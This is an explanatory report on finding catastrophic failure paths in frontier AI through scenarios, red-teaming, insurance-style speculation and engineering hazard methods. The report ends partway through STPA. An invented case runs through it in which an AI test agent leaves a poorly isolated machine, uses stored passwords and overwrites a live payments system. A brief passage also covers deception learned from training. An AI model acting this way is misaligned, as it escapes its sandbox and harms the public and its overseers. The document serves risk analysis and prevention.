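# Finding catastrophic failure paths in frontier AI with scenarios and red-teaming

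## What scenario-based risk identification is

Scenario-based risk identification means identifying what could go wrong with a technology by describing, step by step, how events could lead to harm. Armed forces, oil companies and nuclear engineers used it long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Today developers, independent evaluators and governments use it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. They look above all for paths to catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help or a nationwide infrastructure failure.

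The practice takes several forms. Analysts write scenarios as narratives or draw them as diagrams. In a tabletop exercise, people play roles (a minister, a company's head of security) in a situation that unfolds as they discuss it. In red-teaming, people try to make a system or a plan fail in order to find its weaknesses. In a staged test, researchers place an AI model in an invented situation and record its behaviour.

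### Origins

The word "scenario" came into planning from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn described possible futures there in stories written as if by people living in them. Pierre Wack brought a version of the method to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. Shell's planners described a few possible futures so that managers would test their plans against more than a straight continuation of the present. The oil shock of 1973 gave the approach its reputation, and a later chief executive credited scenarios with Shell's success. But the evidence for their value is anecdotal, and most of it comes from Shell.

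Nuclear engineers used "scenario" more narrowly than Shell, to mean one chain of events rather than a whole future in which a company may have to operate. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, followed accidents from a first fault, such as a broken pipe, to the damage outside the plant. It used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Writers on AI use "scenario" in both senses.

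Red-teaming comes from war games. In American war games during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet side and tried to defeat its own colleagues' plan. The idea spread to computer security, and by the early 1970s the US Air Force had specialist teams trying to break into its own computer systems. AI developers later borrowed the term and some of the methods.

### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability or a faulty safeguard. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to explain how a hazard differs from a risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in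 less danger than one who does not.

A failure path is the chain of events and conditions that leads from a hazard to a harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In engineering, a scenario describes imagined events that follow one such path. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions that have to hold beforehand, the events in causal order (including human actions), the barriers that may stop the sequence or fail to, and the resulting harm. A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, and by which steps. Touzet and colleagues use that term only for cases with an adversary who intends the harm, but note that other sources use it more widely. The wider sense suits AI better, since a model can cause harm that nobody intended.

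Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong. Risk estimation comes afterwards and means judging how likely a scenario is and how much harm it would do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) follow the international standard ISO 31000 in treating these as separate stages, after planning and before evaluation and mitigation. They say most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so risk identification is often incomplete. Touzet and colleagues say that what companies publish as risk estimates consists largely of scores for what a model can do. Such scores are an input to a risk estimate, but they include neither a likelihood nor an amount of harm. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are now asked to model systemic risks.

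In practice, the two stages overlap. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* distinguishes the worst-case accident scenario, the most harmful one physically possible however unlikely, from the worst credible scenario, the most harmful one people find plausible. An analyst who collects only credible scenarios has already judged likelihood, usually without recording that judgement, and has excluded the scenarios that seemed implausible before anyone could estimate their probability.

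### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

Most of this vocabulary goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear safety. They proposed that to ask about a risk is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

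R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same value as the certainty of one death, though these are very different to anyone concerned with catastrophe. The set of triplets preserves the difference because it lists each scenario's probability and consequence separately.

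Everything in the set depends on the first question, because a scenario missing from the list is never assigned a probability or damage. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) later marked the set with a small "c" for "complete", to stress that the analyst wants all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. He also advised starting the list by writing down, very clearly, the "as planned" scenario, S₀, in which everything goes right. A failure is then a departure from S₀, and the analyst can look for failures by asking at each point in the plan what could go wrong.

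### Three states of knowledge

How much of the triplets an analyst can fill in depends on what they know. In the easiest situation, the analyst knows the odds. A fire insurer, for example, cannot tell which house will burn but has records of how many do. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for this situation, in which calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases.

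Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to be grouped with them, where one can name the event but has no basis for estimating its odds. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which in 2024 asked insurers to work out their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario gives the street corner, the hour, 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 and the direction of the wind. This description let insurers estimate the damage even though nothing of the kind had happened.

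The remaining state covers events that nobody has thought of. Knight mentioned them in a single sentence, as occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Carpenter and colleagues make them central, dividing possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those still unimagined. This division does not exactly match Knight's, because an event that has happened once has been observed but may still have no usable odds.

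Frontier AI is likely to have more of these unimagined events than other technologies. Carpenter and colleagues compare it with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to test for it and what harm it does. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes a double uncertainty for frontier models, about how likely their effects are and about what those effects will be and whom they will reach. One reason is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use from which an analyst could start, and what it can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software that people later connect to it. Another reason, which Touzet and colleagues stress, is that the model's inner workings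 come from training and were not designed part by part, so there is no blueprint to check for parts that might fail.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had made a similar complaint about nuclear power. They argued that the list of things that can go wrong is endless and every analysis stops somewhere, so the scenarios to worry about are the ones left off the list. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a point about the method but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because every alternative also needs a risk analysis, which would have the same gap. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list and basing its probability on the fact that no unlisted scenario has yet occurred.

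A long record without surprises can nearly rule out a high rate of them, but not a low one. Suppose that surprises arrive at a constant average rate *f*, so that the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−fT). With one surprise per 100 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record over 1,000 reactor-years is about 1 in 22,000. With one per 10,000 reactor-years, it is about 90%. The record also understates past surprises, because analysts add each one to the list of known scenarios and reset the count for "other" to zero. A fairer measure would count how often events have forced the list to grow. For frontier AI the estimate is weaker still, because developers replace their models within months and experience with one carries over only partly to the next. Even a good estimate for "other" would not show engineers what to fix, because it doesn't identify any specific failure.

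Open-ended red-teaming is a search for any failure, rather than one named in advance, and is meant to shrink that line by discovering new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of companies' safety documents, counts both new areas of risk and new paths to harm within a known area, such as a path that might open up when a model becomes able to take in much longer texts. One framework scored 0% on this criterion. It provided for red-teaming by human experts, but not to find unknown risks.

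### An invented example: three days without payments

In the following hypothetical case, a contractor is testing an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use software tools on its own.

1. The contractor gives the agent a task: break into a copy of a bank's network on an isolated test machine.
2. The machine is not fully isolated. A wrong setting leaves it connected to the contractor's office network, and the agent finds the connection while it looks for a way to complete the task.
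3. On the office network the agent finds stored passwords for the national payments system, which the contractor also helps to maintain.
4. The agent logs in and, as though the live system were part of the exercise, overwrites the settings of the servers that process payments.
5. The faulty settings copy themselves to the backup site. The payments system goes offline, and engineers need three days to rebuild it.

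This meets Touzet and colleagues' standard for a scenario because it has a hazard (an agent able to break into networks), barriers that fail (the machine's isolation, the protection of the passwords, the backup site) and a harm (three days in which shops cannot take cards and employers cannot pay wages).

- A rival announces a new model, and the developer brings its own launch forward by six weeks. The contractor sets up the test in two days, where it would normally take two weeks.
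- Nobody checks the contractor's network settings. The developer's staff think that the contractor does so, and the contractor relies on the defaults of its cloud supplier.
- The regulator can ask for documents but has no power to inspect a test site. Its files contain a letter in which the contractor states that its test machines are isolated.

Each of these is a structural cause, meaning a political, economic or organisational condition that makes a failure possible or more likely. The connection at step 2 is bad luck in the five-step version, but in the longer version the hurry helps to produce the wrong setting and also takes away the time someone might have used to find it. The hurry is therefore a common cause, which is a single condition that weakens several safeguards at once.

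Common causes affect how likely a scenario is, as well as how it unfolds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that contractors leave a connection open in 10% of tests and that reviewers overlook such a fault 10% of the time. If the two failures were independent, both would occur in 1% of tests. Now suppose that half of all tests are rushed, and that each failure has a 19% chance of occurring in a rushed test and a 1% chance in any other. The averages are still 10%, but both failures now occur together in 1.8% of tests. An analyst who leaves out the rush underestimates the probability of a double failure by almost half, even with correct averages for both safeguards.

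### The omission criticism

A common criticism of AI catastrophe scenarios is that, like the five-step version, they start at the model and leave out the political, economic and organisational developments that lead to the harm. Critics claim both that scenarios omit these developments and that the omission matters because it hides failure paths or remedies that a fuller scenario would have revealed. The evidence for these two claims may differ.

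Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, offers some support for the first claim. It defines threat models as "descriptions of and proximal pathways to existential catastrophes", and a proximal pathway is the last stretch before the catastrophe. The group notes that published classifications of AI risk include competitive racing and organisational failure, but that many discussions cover only AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own. It gives a few examples of this but no count. The same review also describes scenario work that includes many political factors. Kilian and colleagues built scenarios from 14 features of the world, among them competition between states, international governance and coordination between companies. The features allow 15,116,544 combinations, which the researchers reduced to four using a survey of experts and a computer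 method. Those four are scenarios in the Shell sense, however, so each describes a whole future and does not trace a specific chain of events, such as how one contractor's test machine comes to have an open connection.

The second claim is harder to judge, and there is a reasonable case for the short version. Causes can always be traced further back, so the writer has to choose where a scenario starts, and the best choice depends on who will use it. The Atlanta scenario starts with the explosion and doesn't cover who built the bomb, but it gives an insurer enough to estimate losses. An engineer who has to isolate a test machine can work from the five steps, because closing the connection at step 2 prevents the accident whatever powers the regulator had. Adding earlier causes also makes a scenario more specific, and so less likely to happen exactly as described. One objection to the short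 version is that closing one connection doesn't prevent an accident involving the next contractor who works to the same deadline.

Established risk management does account for structural causes. Ziosi and colleagues put the "external context", including socio-economic and political factors, into the planning stage, before anyone lists hazards. Kaplan's rule about S₀ can also bring in structural causes, depending on what the plan includes. If the plan is only "the agent completes its task on an isolated machine", every departure from it will be technical. Adding "a second person has checked the network settings, the test had its normal two weeks, and an inspector could have visited" makes the three earlier developments count as departures too.

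## The theoretical case for imagining catastrophes

A list of what can go wrong contains only what somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, argues that people should therefore lengthen the list on purpose. It proposes that one group regularly write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often each one would occur and how much it would cost. The paper supports the proposal with a mathematical model and uses the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which produced the Atlanta scenario, as its working example.

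### The Lucretius problem

The argument starts from the fact that events can be worse than any on record, though people often assume they can't. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, named this mistake the Lucretius problem after the Roman poet. Farnam Street's *Lucretius Problem* reprints a passage in which Taleb describes risk managers who use the worst recession or war on record as their estimate of the worst to come. They forget that when that event happened, it too was worse than anything on record. *The Lucretius Problem* (Rickard, 2023) quotes the lines by Lucretius, which describe how a river, a tree or a man looks enormous to anyone who has never seen a bigger one.

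The mistake is serious even if the risk stays the same. Suppose each year's largest loss is an independent draw from the same distribution. The largest loss of a century is then equally likely to fall in any of its hundred years, so after fifty years of records there is a 50% chance that the next fifty will bring a larger loss than any recorded. Carpenter and colleagues expect frontier AI to be less stable. The worst possible harm may grow over time, or harms just short of the worst may become more common, and either change would raise the chance above 50%.

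If every possible catastrophe has some chance of happening, history will eventually reveal even those that nobody has imagined, but this may take a very long time, and each discovery will be a disaster. Speculation can move events from unimagined to imagined before they occur. In the model, nobody forgets a catastrophe once someone has described it, and the description always contains enough detail for others to estimate the loss.

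### Writers and underwriters

The procedure is a loop.

1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes one detailed catastrophe.
2. Underwriters read it and estimate how often such an event would occur and how large the loss would be.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed events into what the paper calls the process-knowable risk estimate.
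5. The agency publishes the narrative and the figures.
6. It writes another catastrophe, and the loop begins again.

A risk estimate cannot include events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and forget how much they have still not imagined.

The terrorism programme arose from a similar lack of data. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers did not know how often further attacks would come or how large they would be. Hillman (2002), in *Terrorism Insurance*, told Congress that insurers had decided terrorism was not an insurable risk. Congress responded with a scheme in which the government pays part of the largest losses. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has also sent insurers a description of an imagined attack as part of its data call. US Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026)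 confirms that participation is compulsory and that the attack is new each year, though small insurers can skip the question about it. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, put the response rate at 90% or more.

The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes a scenario in which an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, also disrupts the cloud services that run there. Responses to the scenario add up to about $14.6 billion in insured losses. Damaged property and injured workers account for about $1.6 billion of this and cyber policies for almost all the rest, so an analyst who considered only the physical harm would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

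The Treasury asks insurers what the attack would cost them and how they, their reinsurers and the government would split the loss. It does not ask how often such an attack would happen, which underwriters in the proposed loop would also have to estimate. The programme is therefore a precedent only for estimating losses, and frequency is probably harder to estimate. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that five years after the September 11 attacks, a presidential working group still found the frequency of terrorism so uncertain that it could hardly predict how the insurance market would develop. RMS, which sells catastrophe models, blamed doubts about modelling terrorism on a prejudice that human violence cannot be analysed quantitatively, and cited Lewis Fry Richardson, the meteorologist who compiled statistics on wars. But underwriters of AI catastrophes would have no record of past events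 like the one Richardson used.

### What counts as a catastrophic narrative

Carpenter and colleagues formally define the text that the agency writes as consisting of events that lead to a catastrophe and the actors involved. People and machines can act separately or jointly, and nature can act on its own, as in a storm. Each event also has a context, which includes details such as the place or the number of people present.

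The events form a graph. Each arrow runs from an earlier event to a later one, so the graph has no loops. The arrow is labeled with the actor and action that lead from the first event to the second, and the actor must appear in both. Every event connects to at least one other. In the invented payments case, one arrow runs from the open network connection to the stored passwords, with the AI agent as the actor and its search as the action. The fact that the contractor also maintains the payments system is context.

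The definition also requires that no relevant event is missing between two connected ones. Writers cannot be sure they have met this condition, because there may be a relevant event they have not thought of.

A stricter version, the counterfactual narrative, has at least one event whose occurrence depends on an earlier choice by a person or machine. In the payments case, the choice could be whether a second person checks the contractor's network settings. Carpenter and colleagues want narratives to include such choices because they are points where someone could intervene.

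A detailed narrative doesn't specify which events the underwriter's frequency should cover. An attack on one street corner at one hour will almost certainly never happen exactly as written. The underwriter could instead estimate the frequency of all similar attacks, but then the agency must make sure that its next narrative is not one of them, or it will count the same losses twice. Carpenter and colleagues note that losses can be added up only if the categories of events don't overlap, but they give no rule for drawing the boundaries.

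### The loss model

For one type of catastrophe, the model follows a running balance over time:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The first term is a steady trend and the second is random fluctuation around it. The terms in brackets are the losses from the N(t) catastrophes that have happened by time *t*. Catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss is λξ a year. A catastrophe last month makes another one neither more nor less likely this month.

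Next, Carpenter and colleagues compare the speculator, who goes through the loop, with an unspeculative analyst who relies on recorded events. The unspeculative analyst still notices an imagined risk with probability π, perhaps from general reading. Lemma 1 in the paper gives this analyst's average error for one type of catastrophe:

error = (π − 1)λξ

With several types, the errors add up. Suppose the underwriters expect an event once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) at an average cost of $50 billion. The speculator's expected loss is $1 billion a year. With π = 0.3, the unspeculative analyst's figure averages $0.3 billion, which is $0.7 billion too low.

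But it is too low only relative to the speculator's estimate, because the formula does not include the true loss. If the event really occurs once in 500 years, the ranking is reversed.

| Expected loss, $ billion a year | True frequency 0.02 | True frequency 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Speculator's estimate | 1.0 (correct) | 1.0 (0.9 too high) |
| Unspeculative analyst's estimate | 0.3 (0.7 too low) | 0.3 (0.2 too high) |

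The unspeculative analyst's figure is the same in both columns because it is a fixed share of the speculator's. Carpenter and colleagues assume that this analyst cannot independently reach a better estimate. With π = 0.3, the unspeculative analyst ends up nearer the truth whenever the true loss is below 65% of the speculator's figure (in general, below (1 + π)/2). This is more luck than skill, because overlooking most of the risk happens to cancel part of the speculator's overestimate. Lemma 1 therefore shows how far apart two analysts will be if one ignores most of what the other has written down, but not that speculation makes estimates more accurate.

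When they extend this comparison, Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the speculator's loss figures that average out to zero. These errors add noise to the estimate but no bias, so they cannot represent an event whose frequency everyone has overstated tenfold. The paper treats one-sided overestimates separately, as a problem of anxious writers and underwriters.

Lemma 2 compares how much the two analysts expect losses to vary from year to year. The unspeculative analyst's variance is lower than the speculator's by (1 − π)λ(σ_Z² + ξ²), where σ_Z is the standard deviation of the loss from a single catastrophe. (An earlier variance formula in the paper has ξ in place of ξ², which cannot be right because σ_Z² is in squared dollars and ξ is in dollars.) If σ_Z is also $50 billion, the speculator's variance is 0.02 × (2,500 + 2,500) = 100, so the standard deviation is $10 billion a year.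 The unspeculative analyst's variance is 30, and the standard deviation is about $5.5 billion. If the speculator is right, an insurer who relied on the lower figure would keep too little money in reserve for a bad year.

The most important assumption for risk identification is in the paper's definition of the process, where each round of speculation moves an event from unimagined to imagined. The model therefore assumes rather than shows that writing scenarios uncovers anything new. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic events, or events similar to ones they already know, and that some events may remain unimagined however varied the writers are. Neither their paper nor the 2026 essay gives an example of a failure path that the terrorism data call uncovered.

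### Sceptical underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues address the worry about overestimates by separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their frequency. A writer may come to believe a frightening story, and psychologists have run experiments on whether vivid scenarios make events seem more likely. An underwriter who didn't help write the story can judge it with more detachment and give it a low frequency.

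The paper works through this using a "red line event", whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would prohibit or delay the adoption of AI. If both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious, speculation can set off a false alarm that the analyst who doesn't speculate would have avoided. This is more likely in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one. If only the writers are anxious, the underwriters correct them by lowering the frequency as the story becomes more extreme. If a writer raises the loss in the example from $50 billion to $500 billion, the underwriters would have to cut the frequency from 0.02 to 0.002 to keep the expected loss at $1 billion a year.

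The model doesn't explain why underwriters would cut the estimated frequency by the right amount. Carpenter and colleagues take the correction as given and say that it would probably depend on the underwriters' experience, expertise and capacity. Underwriters of fire or storm insurance gain that experience from claims, which show them when they were wrong. Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is no such check for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Habitual scepticism can also do harm. An underwriter who gives every strange story a frequency near zero will do the same to one that is about to come true, repeating the Lucretius problem at a later stage.

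Using many underwriters helps only if they think independently. In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues see it as an advantage that the data call reaches far more companies than private exercises do. They estimate that over 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in scenario exercises at the insurance market Lloyd's in 2023. They also mention that Moody's is developing a commercial tool that assigns the losses to the Treasury's categories. If most insurers bought the same tool, their answers could reflect the judgement of the company that built it.

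### When to stop

Every round costs money, so the paper includes a rule for stopping. The agency should hold another round if writing and underwriting the new narrative would cost no more than the expected gain. The gain includes better estimates, the value of any countermeasures found through the narrative, and a general allowance for keeping options open. To put a dollar value on better estimates, Carpenter and colleagues attach a penalty to each dollar of error in the expected loss and another to errors in the variance.

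With an invented penalty of one cent per dollar of error, correcting the $0.7 billion error in the example is worth $7 million a year. The 2026 essay puts spending on the terrorism programme at between $4 million and $7 million a year, so a round at that price would roughly cover its cost. However, the rule has the same weakness as Lemma 1. If the underwriters exaggerate, it gives the agency more reason to continue. Had they put the frequency at 0.2 instead of 0.02, the error would have looked ten times as large, and the rule would have valued the round at $70 million.

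Carpenter and colleagues prove that there is a single best point to stop speculating, though it may never arrive. If analysts learn from one narrative about others of the same kind, each further round adds less, but new kinds of risk can keep the process going indefinitely. They also show, in Lemma 3, that speculation is worth most at the beginning, before other analysts have caught up through informal speculation. Applying the stopping rule also requires an expected value for the next, still unimagined catastrophe. They assume that such expectations are stable but admit that this assumption may easily fail.

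Imagining catastrophes is easier to justify by the countermeasures it suggests than by the accuracy of its estimates. An engineer who reads the payments scenario can close the open network connection whether the true frequency is 0.02 or 0.002. Frequency still matters for choosing between countermeasures when there isn't money for all of them, but a countermeasure can be useful even if the estimate is poor. Carpenter and colleagues call countermeasures one of the most important benefits of speculation, though the stopping rule includes them only as a quantity *M*. Carpenter and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work.

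The same list includes costs. Malicious people could learn from published narratives. An AI system whose goals conflict with people's could also read them and choose a harmful action that nobody had described. The paper therefore suggests keeping some narratives private, although the loop depends on publication and secrecy would make it harder for groups to share what they find.

### Slow change, feedback and linked risks

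Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave slow change out of the exercise. The running balance has a trend and a fluctuation term, but speculators never revise their view of either and concentrate on sudden catastrophes. An underwriter can't estimate a frequency for a harm that builds up over years without any single event. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over more of the economy and the state, would mostly belong to the trend.

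The model leaves out feedback because it assumes that past catastrophes don't affect the chance of later ones. In practice, the authors say, one successful attack may lead to several more once others learn how it worked. The model also treats different types of catastrophe as independent, although the authors note that damage to power grids and transport can seriously affect financial markets. They argue that their main result still holds when such links exist. This is correct for the expected loss, as long as each type's frequency already includes the extra events that the links cause, because expected losses add up whether or not the events are independent.

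The chance of an extremely bad year, however, depends heavily on the links between catastrophes. Suppose two types of catastrophe each occur with a frequency of 0.02 a year and cost $50 billion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion a year whether or not they are linked. If they are independent, both will occur in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If a common cause always triggers them together, both will occur about once in 50 years, with an average combined loss of $100 billion. Someone who wrongly assumes independence could misjudge whether a country would survive its worst year, even with perfect figures for each type of catastrophe.

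A writer can partly avoid this problem by describing the linked events in one narrative. In 2026, for example, the Treasury described the damaged data centres and the failing cloud services as parts of a single attack. The underwriters then estimate the joint loss directly, without a formula for the connection. But this works only for links the writer has already noticed.

### Where structural causes fit

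The definition of a narrative has no separate place for laws, markets or organisations, but a writer can still include them to some extent, as the three earlier developments in the payments case show.

If companies count as human actors, the graph can include both the rival's announcement and the developer's earlier launch date as events. Arrows can then lead from the new date to the contractor's hurried set-up, and from there to both the wrong network setting and the missing check, so the graph can represent a common cause. It can also represent a race between two companies, even though it can't contain loops, because the writer can make each round a separate event. The failure to check the settings fits the counterfactual version, since somebody could have checked them and did not.

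The regulator's lack of power to inspect test sites is harder to include because it is a standing condition, not an event. The writer can mention it as context for other events, or go back to the day the legislature voted on the regulator's powers and present it as the result of a decision that could have gone differently. Structural conditions that nobody chose, such as a gradual loss of experienced staff, can only serve as context.

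The numbers carry less information about structural causes. The underwriters give one frequency for the whole narrative and no probabilities for the links between its events. They might raise their figure after reading that the contractor was in a hurry, but the agency would receive only the final figure and could not tell how much of the risk a normal two-week schedule would remove.

The paper's own AI example leaves out earlier events that its definition would allow. It begins when a person who already intends an attack gains access to a capable model, and doesn't explain who made the model available, under what commercial pressure or under which rules. The countermeasures include monitoring requests to AI models, watching laboratories and warning the public, but none concerns the decision to release the model. The example slightly supports the criticism that scenarios which start at the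 model also hide remedies, though it is only one illustration, meant to explain a definition.

### Later replies and trials

Nobody appears to have tried the full loop on AI catastrophes. The August 2026 essay still proposes that the US government set it up, modelled on the terrorism programme. In it, Carpenter and his new co-authors address the objection that AI catastrophes could be much larger than the events in the data call and could trigger one another. They reply that much of the damage would be of kinds that insurers already study, since a large cyberattack costs roughly the same whether or not AI was involved. That is a fair reason to trust estimates of the losses, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often they would occur. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, which again depends on underwriters making the right correction.

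Other writers on AI insurance disagree about what insurers can do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks, and proposes catastrophe bonds to pass them on to investors. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful. It envisages AI coverage with limits in the billions by 2030, with catastrophe modelling as one of eight parts of an insurance system. It also warns that many customers depend on a few AI developers, so their losses could come all at once, and that actuaries will struggle to keep up with the technology. Both problems are hard to capture in a model that assumes independent events and constant frequencies.

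Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether speculation has any value is to try it. A trial comparing speculators' estimates with those of unspeculative analysts would only reproduce Lemma 1. A more useful trial would record in advance which failure paths each group lists, then check which list included the accidents and near misses that later happened.

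## Hazard analysis methods borrowed from engineering

Carpenter and colleagues rely on the writer to think of the next catastrophe. Engineers have procedures for this. They go through a description of a system systematically, asking the same few questions at every point, so that finding a failure path depends less on who does the analysis.

Aerospace and nuclear engineers did much to spread these procedures, often after an accident. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation put a mission's chance of success so low that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis and relied on qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its own *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981,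 after a review group had urged it to use fault and event trees more widely.

### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes an unwanted event at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same question about each answer. Gates connect each event to its possible causes. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below the gate happen, while with an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

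In the payments case, the top event is "the payments system is offline for three days". It happens only if something ruins the live settings AND the backup site fails to take over. The backup can fail because the bad settings are automatically copied to it OR because it is down for maintenance. The agent ruins the live settings only if it acts outside its test AND the network setting is wrong AND nobody has checked that setting AND the passwords are readable. An engineer could also ruin the live settings by mistake, so an OR gate joins this cause to the agent's branch. Searching backward from the outage therefore finds a cause that doesn't involve AI, which a writer who starts from the model has no reason to look for.

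The analyst uses the finished tree to identify the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the harm. One cut set in this tree consists of the agent's excursion, the wrong setting, the missing check, the readable passwords and the copied settings. Closing the open connection breaks that set, but the engineer's mistake and a failed backup would still be enough to cause the same outage. Touzet and colleagues suggest using cut sets to decide which paths to quantify first.

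An event tree runs forward from a first event and branches on whether each safeguard works. Suppose the contractor also has monitoring software that should stop the agent if it leaves the test machine. The tree starts when the agent reaches the office network. If the monitoring works, the agent is stopped. If the monitoring fails but the password protection holds, the agent is loose on the office network without passwords. If both fail, there is a short outage if the backup site takes over and a three-day outage if it doesn't. The original five steps include only the three-day outage. An agent loose on the network might do other damage, so the analyst can start a new tree from that point. Engineers often combine the methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for the chance that each safeguard fails.

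Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubted that either tree could give much insight into AI catastrophes on its own, because both reduce causes to linear chains of yes-or-no events. Commercial pressure is hard to represent this way, because deadlines vary in how tight they are and a company that launches early gives its rival a reason to launch early too.

### Failure modes and bow-ties

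In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes the parts of a system one at a time and lists how each could fail, why, what would follow and what might prevent it. For the contractor's network link, the failure mode is "open when it should be closed", the cause is the cloud supplier's default setting, and the effect is that the test machine can reach the office network. In an extended version, FMECA, the analyst also ranks the failure modes by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually by scoring each of the three and multiplying the scores.

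FMEA covers single failures thoroughly but is weak on combinations. Suppose the analyst scores the open link 4 out of 10 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 6 for difficulty of detection. The product is 72 out of a possible 1,000, which may be too low for anyone to act on. The severity should have been 10 because the office network holds passwords for the national payments system, but those passwords are listed in a different row, so the link's score doesn't reflect them.

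The agent itself is hard to fit into the table because it was working as intended when it looked for a way to finish its task. Touzet and colleagues give a sample row for AI in which the "part" is the training method, the failure mode is deception, the cause is that training rewards answers that fool human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. An analyst can write that row only after someone has thought of deception as a possible failure.

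A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst adds barriers on the left that prevent the event and barriers on the right that limit the damage. In the payments case, the event could be "the agent can log in to the live system". Network isolation and password protection would then be barriers on the left, with the monitoring and the backup site on the right. More detailed versions also show conditions that weaken a barrier and routine work, such as inspections, that keeps it effective.

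The rushed launch fits here as a weakening condition, but the analyst has to write it twice, beside the isolation and beside the monitoring, and the standard diagram has no line to connect the two notes. Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-ties to AI companies for their simplicity, but warned that they do not account for interactions between causes and so do not suit competitive dynamics. They also cite the criticism that drawing a bow-tie often only makes existing knowledge explicit, which is a serious weakness in a method for identifying risks.

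### System-theoretic process analysis

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which no part had failed. One stopped the car ferries on the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the crews had to wait for tow trucks. FMEA would have found nothing wrong with the device, which worked as its designers intended.

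System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance. Its users treat safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to keep a process within safe limits and receives feedback about it. The analysis has four steps.

1. *Define losses and hazards.* A loss is an outcome that the people concerned cannot accept, here three days without payments. "Hazard" has a special meaning in STPA: a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "a test agent can reach a live system". Reversing it gives a constraint, that no test agent may be able to reach a live system.
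2. *Draw the control structure.* The regulator can demand documents from the contractor. The developer's management sets the launch date and approves the test. The contractor configures the machine and can shut the agent down. Alerts, reports and letters travel back as feedback.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst takes every command in the diagram and asks how it could lead to a hazard in four ways: if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
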